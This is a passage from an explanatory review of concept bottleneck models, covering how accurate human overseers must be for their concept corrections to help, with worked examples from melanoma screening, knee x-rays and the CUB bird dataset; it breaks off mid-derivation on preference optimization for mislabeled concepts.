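# How much expertise an overseer needs to usefully intervene on a model's concepts

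## What it means to intervene on a concept, and what an overseer might need to know

Some machine-learning models reach their answers through concepts, which are attributes that a person can name and check, such as "streaks on the skin", "black wings" or "politeness". An overseer is a person or program that inspects these concepts and changes any it thinks the model got wrong. Each such change is called an intervention, and it may change the model's answer. Most of the research concerns image models, especially in medicine and bird identification, but the approach now extends to language. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a built-in concept module and comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used roughly two to sixteen times more computation.

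How much an overseer needs to know matters in practice. Experts can choose the concepts, define them and label thousands of examples, but this is slow and costly. A non-expert can supply a word, a sentence or a handful of examples in minutes. Many more people could correct and steer these models if this rougher input works nearly as well, but if it doesn't, their corrections may make the models worse.

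*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) opens with a model that screens moles for melanoma, a skin cancer, using photographs from a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light. The model first detects dots or streaks, which clinicians use as diagnostic cues, and then uses them to predict melanoma. Suppose it reports "streaks: yes" for one mole, and someone who may or may not be a dermatologist looks at the photograph and changes the entry to "no". The predicted risk falls, which may spare the patient a needless biopsy or may cause a cancer to be missed.

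A lay overseer could see dark lines at the edge of a mole and still not know whether they count as streaks, because the clinical concept is narrower than the everyday word. Streaks are heavily pigmented, finger-like projections at the border of a lesion, according to *Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma*. Regular streaks sit symmetrically around the whole edge and occur in two kinds of benign mole as well as in melanoma. Irregular streaks appear at only some edges. In *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, 106 dermatologists checked photographs for a list of features suggestive of malignancy. The list included irregular streaks, and the definition excluded lines that join the mole's network of pigment.

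Dermatologists don't always agree with each other, either. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont et al., 2022) compared five observers on 200 images. Agreement on streaks was 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement on "structureless brown areas" was 0.05. Two of the five had less than five years' experience with dermoscopy, so the figures don't describe only top specialists, but they make it hard to treat "what an expert would say" as a fixed standard.

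### The concept bottleneck model

The usual design for a model of this kind is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced its modern form. It has two parts. A function *g* maps the input *x* (the pixels) to a list of predicted concepts ĉ, and a function *f* maps those concepts to the predicted answer ŷ, so that

ŷ = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

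All the information *f* receives about the photograph passes through ĉ, the bottleneck. To build one, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary neural network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for units that departed from their concept labels. The model therefore needs concept labels for its training examples but not for new inputs.

An intervention replaces one predicted concept ĉ<sub>j</sub> with another value and runs *f* again. If *g* gives "streaks" a probability of 0.9 and the overseer enters 0, then *f* recomputes the answer using 0 for "streaks" and leaving every other concept unchanged. The overseer is changing the model's estimate of the concept, which can help even if the concept does not cause the answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Even if swelling does not cause arthritis, it may predict the disease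 well, so correcting its value can improve the prediction.

One test of the idea used 36,369 knee x-rays. The task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Accuracy on bird photographs also rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts.

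All of these corrections were made by an "oracle", a program that stood in for the human overseer by looking up the recorded value of each concept. Its corrections were therefore always definite and always right by the standard of the dataset. On the x-rays, it also started with the most helpful concepts, because the researchers had ranked them beforehand by how much correcting each one improved the grades on a separate set of images. On the birds, it picked groups of concepts at random, which probably explains part of the slower gain.

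Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic because they had assumed that experts identify concepts without mistakes. They wrote that careful human studies would be needed to show a real benefit from a radiologist and a model working together. They expected domain experts to make the corrections, but they also thought the method useful wherever a user can identify a concept (wing colour) more easily than the answer (the exact species), which is true of many non-experts.

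Later work usually assumed an oracle. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, criticised this assumption because real people make mistakes and are often unsure. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, still considered it unknown whether the original gains would carry over to people, so they ran trials to find out. Those trials had no group working without AI support, as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out, so they could not show how much the support had helped. An oracle experiment shows how much correct information helps a model, but not who can supply that information.

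### The bird photographs behind much of the evidence

Much of the research relies on one dataset, CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 and found that 72 used it. The next most popular dataset appeared in 22.

Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took their 312 yes-or-no attributes, in 28 groups such as belly colour, from an online tool for identifying birds. The choice of concepts therefore drew indirectly on birders' knowledge, but the labelling was done by lay workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

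The labels were noisy. A single crowd worker had provided each one, and some workers chose "red" for a species' belly where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues corrected for this by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. The procedure doesn't account for differences between males and females or between young and adult birds, as the researchers acknowledged.

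Later researchers have commonly used the same 112 attributes, and the smoothing affects what a simulated correction means. When the oracle "corrects" the wing colour in a photograph, it enters the colour that most labellers gave for the species, provided the part is visible. A lay person looking at one badly lit bird has no access to that value, and a birder would have to recognise the species first, which would leave the model little to add. CUB results therefore show lay labels at their best, after dozens of people's errors have cancelled out, and are a poor guide to a single lay person's corrections.

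### Four tasks

An overseer, or the people who prepare a model for the overseer, may do four tasks, and knowledge that is essential for one may be unnecessary for another.

Someone has to choose the concepts before training. For the knee x-rays, medical practice had largely settled the choice, because radiologists already use features like bone spurs to assign the grade. The same is true of *SkinCon* (2023), a dataset of skin-disease images, for which two dermatologists selected 48 standard descriptive terms such as "plaque" and "scale". In both cases, the people training the model then shortened the list. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of eighteen clinical features because at least 95% of the x-rays lacked them, and keeping them made the grades less accurate. Furby and colleagues kept only the 22 SkinCon terms that occurred at least fifty times. Such cuts can remove signs that matter a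 great deal to doctors but are too rare in the data for a model to use.

Most of the cost is in labelling examples. A dataset with *m* concepts needs *m* times the annotation, as Skirzyński and colleagues note, and this is the main reason so few exist. Domain experts labelled SkinCon and radiologists labelled the x-rays, but even there money was limited in places. Two radiologists gave each x-ray an overall grade, and a third settled certain disagreements, but a single reader assessed most of the individual concepts.

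Correcting a case is the "streaks" example. The overseer has one photograph and one doubtful concept, and the consequences fall on one patient.

Correcting a single case leaves the concept predictor *g* unchanged, so similar errors can recur on the next patient. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses this by adding corrected cases to the training data and updating the model without fully retraining it. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) instead ties the model's concepts to prototypes, which are learned examples that the overseer can view as images. The overseer can relabel a prototype or delete one that reflects a spurious pattern. Such an edit affects every later case that depends on the prototype, so an overseer's mistaken belief about streaks could do far more damage here than in the correction of a single mole.

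### Two kinds of expertise

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues for describing an overseer's knowledge in three contexts rather than on a single scale from novice to expert. The contexts are machine learning, the subject of the data, and the social and physical surroundings in which people use the system. Within each context, the paper separates formal theory, practical skill with tools, and personal experience. By this account, a nurse who has looked at moles for twenty years and a medical student who has memorised the definition of a streak have different kinds of knowledge about the same subject.

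The most useful distinction for interventions is between domain expertise, or knowledge of the subject, and model expertise, or knowledge of how the model works and responds to edits. A dermatologist can say whether a mole has streaks without knowing which of the model's concepts is worth correcting or what will happen when she corrects it.

Finding the right concept is hard when the list is long. Models that obtain their concepts without human annotation often use hundreds or even thousands of them, and *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes direct user intervention on such models as nearly infeasible for that reason.

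Correcting a model's concepts can also make its predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with little weight on the concept labels and much on the final grade, and its error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. The model's "bone spur" value didn't mean quite what a radiologist means by a bone spur, so a medically correct value was the wrong input. In some of their bird models, *f* took unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious number for "no", a problem few ornithologists would think to ask about. The researchers used the 5th percentile of each concept's training scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

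A related complication is leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines as information in a model's concept values beyond what the concepts mean. For instance, the value for "streaks" might be higher for every mole that looks malignant for some other reason, and *f* can learn to use that. An overseer who overwrites the value may then erase information without knowing it was there. A person looking at a screen of concepts and percentages cannot detect leakage, though researchers can expose it by scrambling the concept labels before training, as in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage may be necessary for an accurate model when the concept list omits something important, as most lists do, and that suitable training can keep interventions effective.

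### What a rough specification looks like

A coarse specification gives a concept without expert definition or expert labelling. It can take several forms, and they lose different things.

A concept can be a broad category that groups several subtypes. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test with cartoon robots of two types, in which foot shape can be a single concept (pointy or flat) or ten separate subtypes. The broad concept loses no relevant information if the true rule depends only on pointy versus flat, but if the rule depends on a subtype, even careful use of the broad concept can't recover it.

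*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) provides a real example from dermatology. The researchers began with 31 fine features on which twenty specialists often disagreed, merged them into broader ones, and asked users of a smartphone app to identify six of these. For "lines", the category that contains streaks, the median agreement between a crowd member and the majority view of five dermatologists was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected scale. For network structures it was 0.84. These results support lay labelling of broad concepts less strongly than they appear to, because the "untrained" crowd was screened and included people with medical training. The researchers discarded anyone who scored below 83% on images with known answers, and of the 190 users who gave their occupation, 23 were physicians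 and 72 were medical students. The images were also carefully chosen for quality. Merging the features also removed a distinction that helps with diagnosis, because "lines" groups the starburst pattern of regular streaks, which occurs in some benign moles, with branched streaks and other patterns. The crowd could therefore agree with the dermatologists about lines without anyone having recorded which pattern was present.

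Writing a short description takes even less effort. In some systems, a developer writes questions, a language model answers them about each input, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a decision. Skirzyński and colleagues treat these systems as concept bottleneck models in which the questions are the concepts. A phrase such as "politeness" can also be the starting point for steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. But a description only works if another model can interpret it. Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that models can do this for highly specialised subjects, and some concepts are hard to put into words.

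An overseer can also point to a few examples, such as three photographs of moles with streaks, without defining the concept. Relabelling a prototype works this way. Examples avoid the problem of vocabulary, but they don't establish which shared feature the overseer means, since the three moles may also all be large or all be on the back.

Finally, an overseer may be unsure. Collins and colleagues argue that people should be able to express uncertainty, since forcing a doctor to declare a doubtful lesion present or absent may be less safe. The CUB labellers could mark their answers "Guessing", "Probably" or "Definitely". But a concept bottleneck model needs a number, and "Probably" might mean 0.6 or 0.9. A single mark for the whole group of beak shapes also cannot show that a labeller is quite certain the beak is not rounded and is undecided only between dagger-shaped and pointed.

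## What theory says about how accurate an overseer must be

An overseer who is less accurate than a model can still improve its concepts, but only if the model weighs her answers instead of accepting them outright. An ordinary concept bottleneck model accepts them outright, so she has to be more accurate than the model on the concept she corrects.

### The break-even rule

A model might judge a yes-or-no concept, such as "streaks", correctly on 90 of 100 moles. If an overseer who would be right on 80 enters her own answer for every mole, the number of correct entries falls from 90 to 80, however much their mistakes overlap. Entries change only where she and the model disagree. Because the concept has only two values, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases, so each change either corrects a mistake or creates one.

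In general, if the model's error rate on the concept is *e*<sub>m</sub> and the overseer's is *e*<sub>o</sub>, overwriting changes the concept's accuracy by

(1 − *e*<sub>o</sub>) − (1 − *e*<sub>m</sub>) = *e*<sub>m</sub> − *e*<sub>o</sub>.

An overseer's corrections to a concept produce a net gain only if she errs less often than the model, so her break-even accuracy is the model's accuracy on that concept. This result is exact and requires no independence assumption, but both error rates must be measured on the cases she actually corrects.

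A finer rule is possible if the model gives calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that the concept is present in 30% of the cases where the model gives 0.3. In those cases the model's best guess is "absent", which is right 70% of the time, so an overseer should overrule it only if her own chance of being right is above 70%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out this rule for whole answers, where the best policy hands a case to the human only when the human's chance of being right exceeds the model's highest probability. The rule is a theorem from research on "learning to defer", which trains systems to decide whether a person or a model should answer.

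In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to each concept separately and add a penalty λ each time the system asks a person. The expected loss from asking is then λ plus the overseer's error rate, so asking is better only if *e*<sub>o</sub> + λ < *e*<sub>m</sub>. With λ at 0.1 and a model that is right 75% of the time, the overseer must be right more than 85% of the time. This loss is too hard to minimize directly in training, so the researchers used a substitute loss and proved that it has the same optimum. The proof requires that the concept predictors share no trainable parameters and are not trained on errors in the final answer.

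The accuracy an overseer needs can be low in one setting and very high in another. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, an ordinary concept bottleneck model got 95% of concept values right on the CUB bird dataset, 85% on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 62% on artificial data. An overseer who is right 80% of the time and overwrites every value would lower concept accuracy on the first two and raise it on the third.

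The accuracy an overseer needs varies just as much between concepts in a single model, so an overseer's average accuracy is a poor guide. Skirzyński and colleagues used their cartoon robots to compare a simulated expert that was 80% accurate on every concept with a language model that was about 80% accurate on average. The concept that most needed correcting was whether a robot had knees, which the image model could not detect. The simulated expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model achieved 11% because its answers about knees were also guesses. Swapping the two overseers' answers on knees alone also swapped their gains.

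The overseer's effect also depends on which cases she corrects. For example, a model might be right on 99% of 900 clear moles and 55% of 100 doubtful ones, for a total of 946 correct entries. An overseer with 70% accuracy would lower that total to 700 if she replaced every entry, but raise it to 961 if she replaced only the doubtful ones. This assumes she is also 70% accurate on the doubtful moles, which may be optimistic, since a blurred photograph is hard for anyone to judge.

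Someone also has to know when the overseer is a better judge than the model. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a program can choose perfectly between the two only if its estimate of the human's accuracy is precise enough to identify every case where the human does better. This becomes harder as expertise grows, and is usually impossible if the expert uses information that the program lacks. For example, a doctor might be right 95% of the time about moles that the patient has seen changing and 50% of the time about the rest. If the two kinds are equally common, her average is 72.5%. A program that has only this average will never refer a case to her when the model's confidence is 75%. Yet referring the changing moles to her would raise overall accuracy from 75% to 85%, if the model is equally accurate on both kinds.

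### Weighing an answer instead of accepting it

Overwriting discards the model's own estimate. The alternative is to treat the overseer's answer as evidence and combine it with that estimate by Bayes' rule, as Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, did for a person's label and a model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept the rule is simplest in odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. When the overseer says "present", the odds that the concept is present are multiplied by

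P(she says "present" if it is present) / P(she says "present" if it is absent).

Suppose the model gives 0.3 for streaks, and an overseer who is right 80% of the time, on moles with and without streaks alike, says "present". The new odds are

(0.3/0.7) × (0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.71,

which is a probability of about 0.63. Overwriting would have entered 1. Other starting points give the following results.

| Model's probability of "present" | Break-even accuracy | After "present" from a 60%-accurate overseer | After "present" from an 80%-accurate overseer |
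|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The estimate crosses 0.5 only when the overseer's accuracy is above the break-even level, so the two rules lead to the same yes-or-no decision. They differ when her accuracy is below that level, because her answer then shifts the estimate slightly without reversing it. If the error rates are correct and her mistakes are independent of the model's, a standard result of decision theory guarantees that using her answer this way will not lower the concept's expected accuracy, whatever her own accuracy. Even an overseer who is usually wrong can help, because the rule treats her answer as evidence for the opposite.

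An overseer's "no" can be much more reliable than her "yes", and a single accuracy figure can hide this difference. A lay overseer who takes "streaks" in its everyday sense might spot 95% of real streaks but also report streaks on 35% of the moles that have none. Her "yes" multiplies the odds that streaks are present by only 2.7, which raises a probability estimate of 0.3 to 0.54. Her "no" divides those odds by 13, which lowers the same estimate to 0.03.

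The method worked well when Kerrigan and colleagues applied it to labels that non-experts on Mechanical Turk gave to photographs of everyday objects. On one set of photographs, the workers mislabeled 4.6%, the model 6.1%, and the two combined 2.9%. Ten images with known answers were enough to estimate the error rates usefully, because the researchers assumed from the start that people are mostly right. The model's confidence mattered as well as its accuracy, because an overconfident model leaves the person too little influence and an underconfident one leaves them too much.

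Independence is the weakest of the assumptions, since the overseer and the model usually look at the same photograph. If a hair across the mole looks like a streak to both of them, Bayes' rule counts the same false clue twice. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the combined estimate is wrong whenever the model already uses everything in the image, because the rule still counts the human's answer, which adds nothing. They also tested simulated humans on images of skin lesions. Improving the model's calibration gave the best combined results when the human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but not when the human saw the same image as the model. An overseer may therefore be most useful for what she knows beyond the photograph.

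Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more judges into a yes or no, without information about how the judges' mistakes overlap. They proved that any such rule will do worse than the least accurate judge in some situations, unless it always follows the same judge.

An overseer who is well calibrated overall can be poorly calibrated on the cases where the model disagrees with her. Suppose she is 95% sure of her judgment on each of 100 moles and is right about 95 of them. If the model disagrees with her on ten, and those ten include all five of her mistakes, she is right about only half of the disputed moles.

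The theorem leaves one exception, for a judge who is completely certain and never wrong when certain. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee. The exception suggests a modest role for a non-expert, who could leave the decision to the model except where its mistake is obvious.

### Checking an answer against other concepts

Concepts also tend to occur together. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat, so an answer that fits badly with the others is more likely to be a mistake. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* represents this with latent classes, typical combinations of concepts that the model learns, such as "black wings and a black body". For each image the model gives every class a weight, and within each class *k* it gives every concept *j* a probability *p*<sub>kj</sub>.

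Given an answer about one concept, the model multiplies the weight of each class by the probability of that answer within the class. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and recalculates the remaining concepts. The paper proves that this update is exact if concepts are independent within each class, as the model assumes.

To allow for mistakes, the noise-aware version replaces *p*<sub>kj</sub>, the probability that the concept is present, with the probability that the overseer will say so:

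(1 − ε) *p*<sub>kj</sub> + ε (1 − *p*<sub>kj</sub>),

where ε is her error rate. To see the effect, imagine that earlier answers have given a weight of 0.99 to an all-black class, in which 98% of birds have black wings, and 0.01 to a pale class, in which 5% do. The overseer now says that the wings are not black. If the model trusts her completely, the weight of the all-black class drops to 0.68. If it assumes that she errs 20% of the time, the weight drops only to 0.96. At that error rate, no single answer can change the odds between two classes by more than a factor of four (0.8/0.2).

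A cruder way to allow for mistakes is to enter an 80%-accurate overseer's answer as 0.8 instead of 1, but this still ignores the model's own estimate. The paper used this method for the models it compared with its own latent class model, which performed best under simulated mistakes. But the test supplied the correct ε, which was the same for every concept, and the mistakes were random. A drawback of the latent class model is that an ornithologist who notices a real exception, such as a crow with white feathers in its wings, will have little effect unless the model has a low error rate on record for her.

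### Pooling several non-experts

Several people who each fall short of the break-even accuracy may reach it together. If five people are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if each person is independently right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, a majority vote of eleven people who are each right 70% of the time is right 92% of the time. If each person is usually wrong, larger groups are less accurate. A majority vote of five people with 40% accuracy is right only 32% of the time.

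Shared mistakes reduce the gain from pooling judgments. If 20% of moles have a misleading pattern that fools everyone, and each person is right about 87.5% of the remaining moles, individual accuracy is still 70%, but five people together reach only 79%, and no group can exceed 80%, however large. If all their mistakes are shared, pooling achieves nothing. Lay people who all misunderstand "streaks" in the same way are close to this case, and a clear definition from one expert may help them more than a hundred extra volunteers.

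In an early test, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, 2008) paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for overall positive or negative tone, then compared the ratings with those of six experts. On average, it took the pooled ratings of four workers to agree with the experts as closely as one expert agreed with the others. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. The experts agreed with each other most on fear, so the workers had a higher standard to meet there.

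Counting everyone's vote equally wastes information if some people are more accurate than others. If their mistakes are independent, Bayes' rule gives a person of accuracy *a* a voting weight of log(*a*/(1 − *a*)). One person who is right 90% of the time then outvotes five who are right 60% of the time, and someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version with separate rates for different mistakes, which raised accuracy by about four percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another.

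The weights came from comparing each worker's labels with expert labels, so the method still needed experts to label some examples. Kerrigan and colleagues estimated the error rates without expert labels, using only human labels and model probabilities, though this took more human labels.

Pooling also makes a large difference to corrections on the CUB bird dataset. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that correcting concepts at random or in order of the model's uncertainty made species identification worse without the usual majority vote within each species.

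### Why better concepts may not give better answers

An overseer who judges concepts more accurately than the model will make the model's concepts more accurate, but whether this improves the answer depends on *f*, the part of the model that turns concepts into answers. For example, a simple *f* might report melanoma if a mole has irregular streaks or dots. Suppose a cancerous mole has dots but no streaks, and the model records streaks but no dots. It still correctly reports melanoma, because the two errors cancel out. If an overseer then rightly removes the streaks but doesn't notice the dots, the model misses the cancer.

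*f* may also weight a concept differently than a person would. Skirzyński and colleagues made their robot model ignore knees, as a practitioner might reasonably do because the model could not detect them. With this restriction, correcting every concept raised the model's accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without it.

How *f* is trained also matters. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts on the knee x-rays, they got the most accurate grades from an *f* trained on true concept values. But before any corrections, it did slightly worse than versions trained on the model's own predictions. They concluded that accuracy on concepts and answers is not enough to predict whether corrections will help. In the trials by Furby and colleagues, people often made the concepts more accurate without a matching improvement in the answers.

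Small errors add up when an answer requires many concepts to be right at once. A completed Sudoku is valid only if each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once, and Skirzyński and colleagues treated these 27 conditions as concepts. If a model has an independent error rate ε on each of *m* concepts, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 27 concepts is wrong is about 24% with a 1% error rate per concept and about 56% with a 3% error rate. Similarly, in the experiment, lower image resolution made each concept detector only a few percentage points less accurate but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half.

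By the same formula, an overseer who fills in every concept herself with 95% accuracy on each would get all 27 right on only 25% of boards. To do so on 90% of boards, she would need 99.6% accuracy on each concept. Sudoku is an extreme case because one mistake is enough to reject a valid board, whereas a model that adds up many weak clues can tolerate a few errors. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If they cluster on a few illegible boards instead, more of the other boards will be entirely correct, so shared causes of error help here, although they are harmful when several people vote on one concept.

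## Simulations with overseers who are wrong or unsure

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by giving concept bottleneck models deliberately imperfect answers. Usually a program reverses some of the true concept values at random, so the researchers know how often the simulated overseer is wrong. Overseers can make mistakes when they correct a case, and annotators can make them earlier, when they label the training examples. On the CUB bird photographs, random mistakes do far more damage in the training labels than in the corrections.

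### Wrong answers at correction time

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a direct test in which a simulated overseer gave values for one concept at a time, starting with the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. The program reversed 10% or 20% of the answers, and every model received the same mistakes. The score is the accuracy of the final answer averaged over the series of corrections, from none to all, so it is highest when corrections help early and keep helping.

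The test compared three designs on CUB and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles, with 143 concepts. A "hard" model treats each concept as present or absent and ignores links between concepts. A "stochastic" model estimates how concepts vary together. The latent class model checks each answer against typical combinations of concepts. In the table, the first column of figures shows accuracy before any correction, and the others show average scores.

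| Dataset and model | No corrections | All answers right | 20% wrong, all accepted | 20% wrong, error allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, hard | 67.3 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| CUB, stochastic | 69.9 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| CUB, latent class | 72.4 | 99.3 | 82.3 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 68.8 | 81.9 | 66.6 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, stochastic | 70.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10, latent class | 71.5 | 84.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

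On CIFAR-10, accepting every answer from an overseer who was wrong 20% of the time was worse than never asking her. This is consistent with the break-even rule, because these models misjudge only about 15% of the concepts on their own.

CUB looks like an exception. An overseer who is right 80% of the time should make its concepts worse too, yet accepting all her answers raised the hard model's score from 67.3 to 83.0. This is partly because she began with the concepts on which the model was close to guessing. The rest of the gain probably comes from redundancy in CUB's concepts. After the majority vote, every bird of a species has the same 112 values, so a bird can often be identified even if several of them are wrong. Suppose two species differ on 20 concepts. Random mistakes at a rate of 20% would make a bird look more like the wrong species only if they hit at least 11 of those 20, which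 happens about once in 1,800 cases. The model makes fewer mistakes, but they are likely to occur together. If it confuses a blackbird with a crow, it may be wrong about most of the concepts that distinguish them.

Allowing for error helped the latent class model a great deal on both datasets. The cruder allowance in the other two designs, which enters 0.8 instead of 1, helped on CIFAR-10 but lowered the hard model's score on CUB from 83.0 to 75.5. Even at a 10% error rate, the allowance lowered the hard model's CUB score by almost ten points. This is possibly because a hard model works only with definite values. It may treat 0.8 as a probability and sometimes proceed as if the concept were absent, which would make some correct answers wrong. An exact error rate, which the test supplied in advance, is therefore useful only if the model has a sound way to apply it.

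### Wrong labels during training

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrupted the training labels instead, flipping each one with a fixed probability. They trained a model on the corrupted labels and tested it against the correct ones. On CUB, accuracy fell sharply as the share of wrong labels rose.

| Share of labels flipped | Concepts judged correctly | Species identified correctly | Species identified after correcting every concept |
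|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Wrong species labels mattered little, because flipping the concept labels alone lowered accuracy almost as much as flipping both kinds of label. On AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animals with 85 concepts, accuracy fell more slowly at first, from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% of labels flipped, and then to 41.9% with 40% flipped.

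The last column matters most for an overseer. Even if a perfect expert corrected all 112 concepts, a model trained with 40% of labels flipped would identify fewer birds than a cleanly trained model does with no help. This is because the researchers trained the two halves of the model separately, so *f*, which turns concepts into a species, learned from the same wrong labels as *g*. For one species of sparrow, a grey back was among the most informative concepts in the clean model. With 40% of labels flipped, it had almost no weight, and irrelevant concepts had gained influence. Correcting a concept can't help if *f* has learned the wrong meaning for it, so even an expert overseer needs a model trained on reasonably accurate labels.

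The table also shows that concept accuracy can stay fairly high while species accuracy collapses. The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call "susceptible" because their accuracy fell by more than the average. With 40% of labels flipped, the model's accuracy was only 39.6% on these concepts, against 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the answer were all susceptible. Mostly the same concepts were susceptible when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips.

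Rarity probably explains part of this pattern. Suppose 5% of birds have a concept and 20% of its labels are flipped. Then 23% of birds would be labeled as having it, but only about one in six of those labels would be correct. If half of all birds had the concept, 80% of the positive labels would still be correct. Rare features are often what separates one species from another, so random mistakes may do the most damage to the most valuable labels.

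If the pattern holds elsewhere, a project could have its experts work on a quarter of the concepts and leave the rest to cheaper annotators. That quarter would be hard to find, though. Park and colleagues identified it by comparing the damaged model with one trained on clean labels, which a project short of experts would not have.

By contrast, when both halves were trained together with 40% of labels flipped, the model still identified 50.1% of the birds but got only 57.3% of the concepts right. Since its concepts were barely better than chance, the model was almost certainly passing information about the species through them by leakage. Someone who looked only at its answers would have little reason to suspect that the "black wings" concept no longer reliably indicated black wings. By the break-even rule, even a poor overseer could improve these concepts, but her corrections might also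 destroy the information that *f* was using.

Wrong corrections also do more harm when the training labels contain errors. When Park and colleagues deliberately entered wrong corrections, a model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from the first few, while models trained on flipped labels lost much more from even slight errors. A team that relies on non-experts for both labelling and correction can therefore tolerate fewer wrong corrections than one that uses experts for the labels.

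### Blanks, consistent mistakes and repairs

Leaving a label blank seems to do much less harm than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that removing 70% of CUB's concept labels at random lowered the hard model's accuracy from 67.3% to 65.5%. In a test by Park and colleagues with the same type of image network, flipping 20% of the labels cut accuracy from 69.1% to 49.1%. Some of the difference between these drops comes from training, because the test with missing labels trained both halves of the model together. Still, the results are a good reason to let annotators skip a concept they don't understand.

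Wrong labels also harm the final answer less if they are consistent. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fill in CUB's concepts for each species, and its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. A model trained on them still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 57.7% when 10% of the labels were flipped at random. Because ChatGPT labelled whole species, every bird of a species got the same labels, and the model could learn to tell the species apart. But an overseer who later entered the true wing colour might make such a model's predictions worse, because the concept would no longer mean what its name suggests.

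Several methods reduce the damage from random flips. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours network settings that still work after small changes. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. Choosing which concepts to correct made a bigger difference. Ten correct answers about random concepts raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 62.1%, while ten about the concepts with the least certain predictions raised it to 82.0%. Combining the two methods gave 85.1%. With 40% of labels flipped, the same combination reached only 12.4%.

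Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed how the model learns from each label. In ordinary training, if the model gives the recorded label a probability *p*, the label pulls the prediction towards itself with a strength of 1 − *p*. In preference optimization, the model first draws a guess from its own probabilities. If the guess matches the recorded label, nothing changes. If not, training treats the label as better than the guess, without assuming that it is correct. A mismatch happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the average pull becomes

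(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)².

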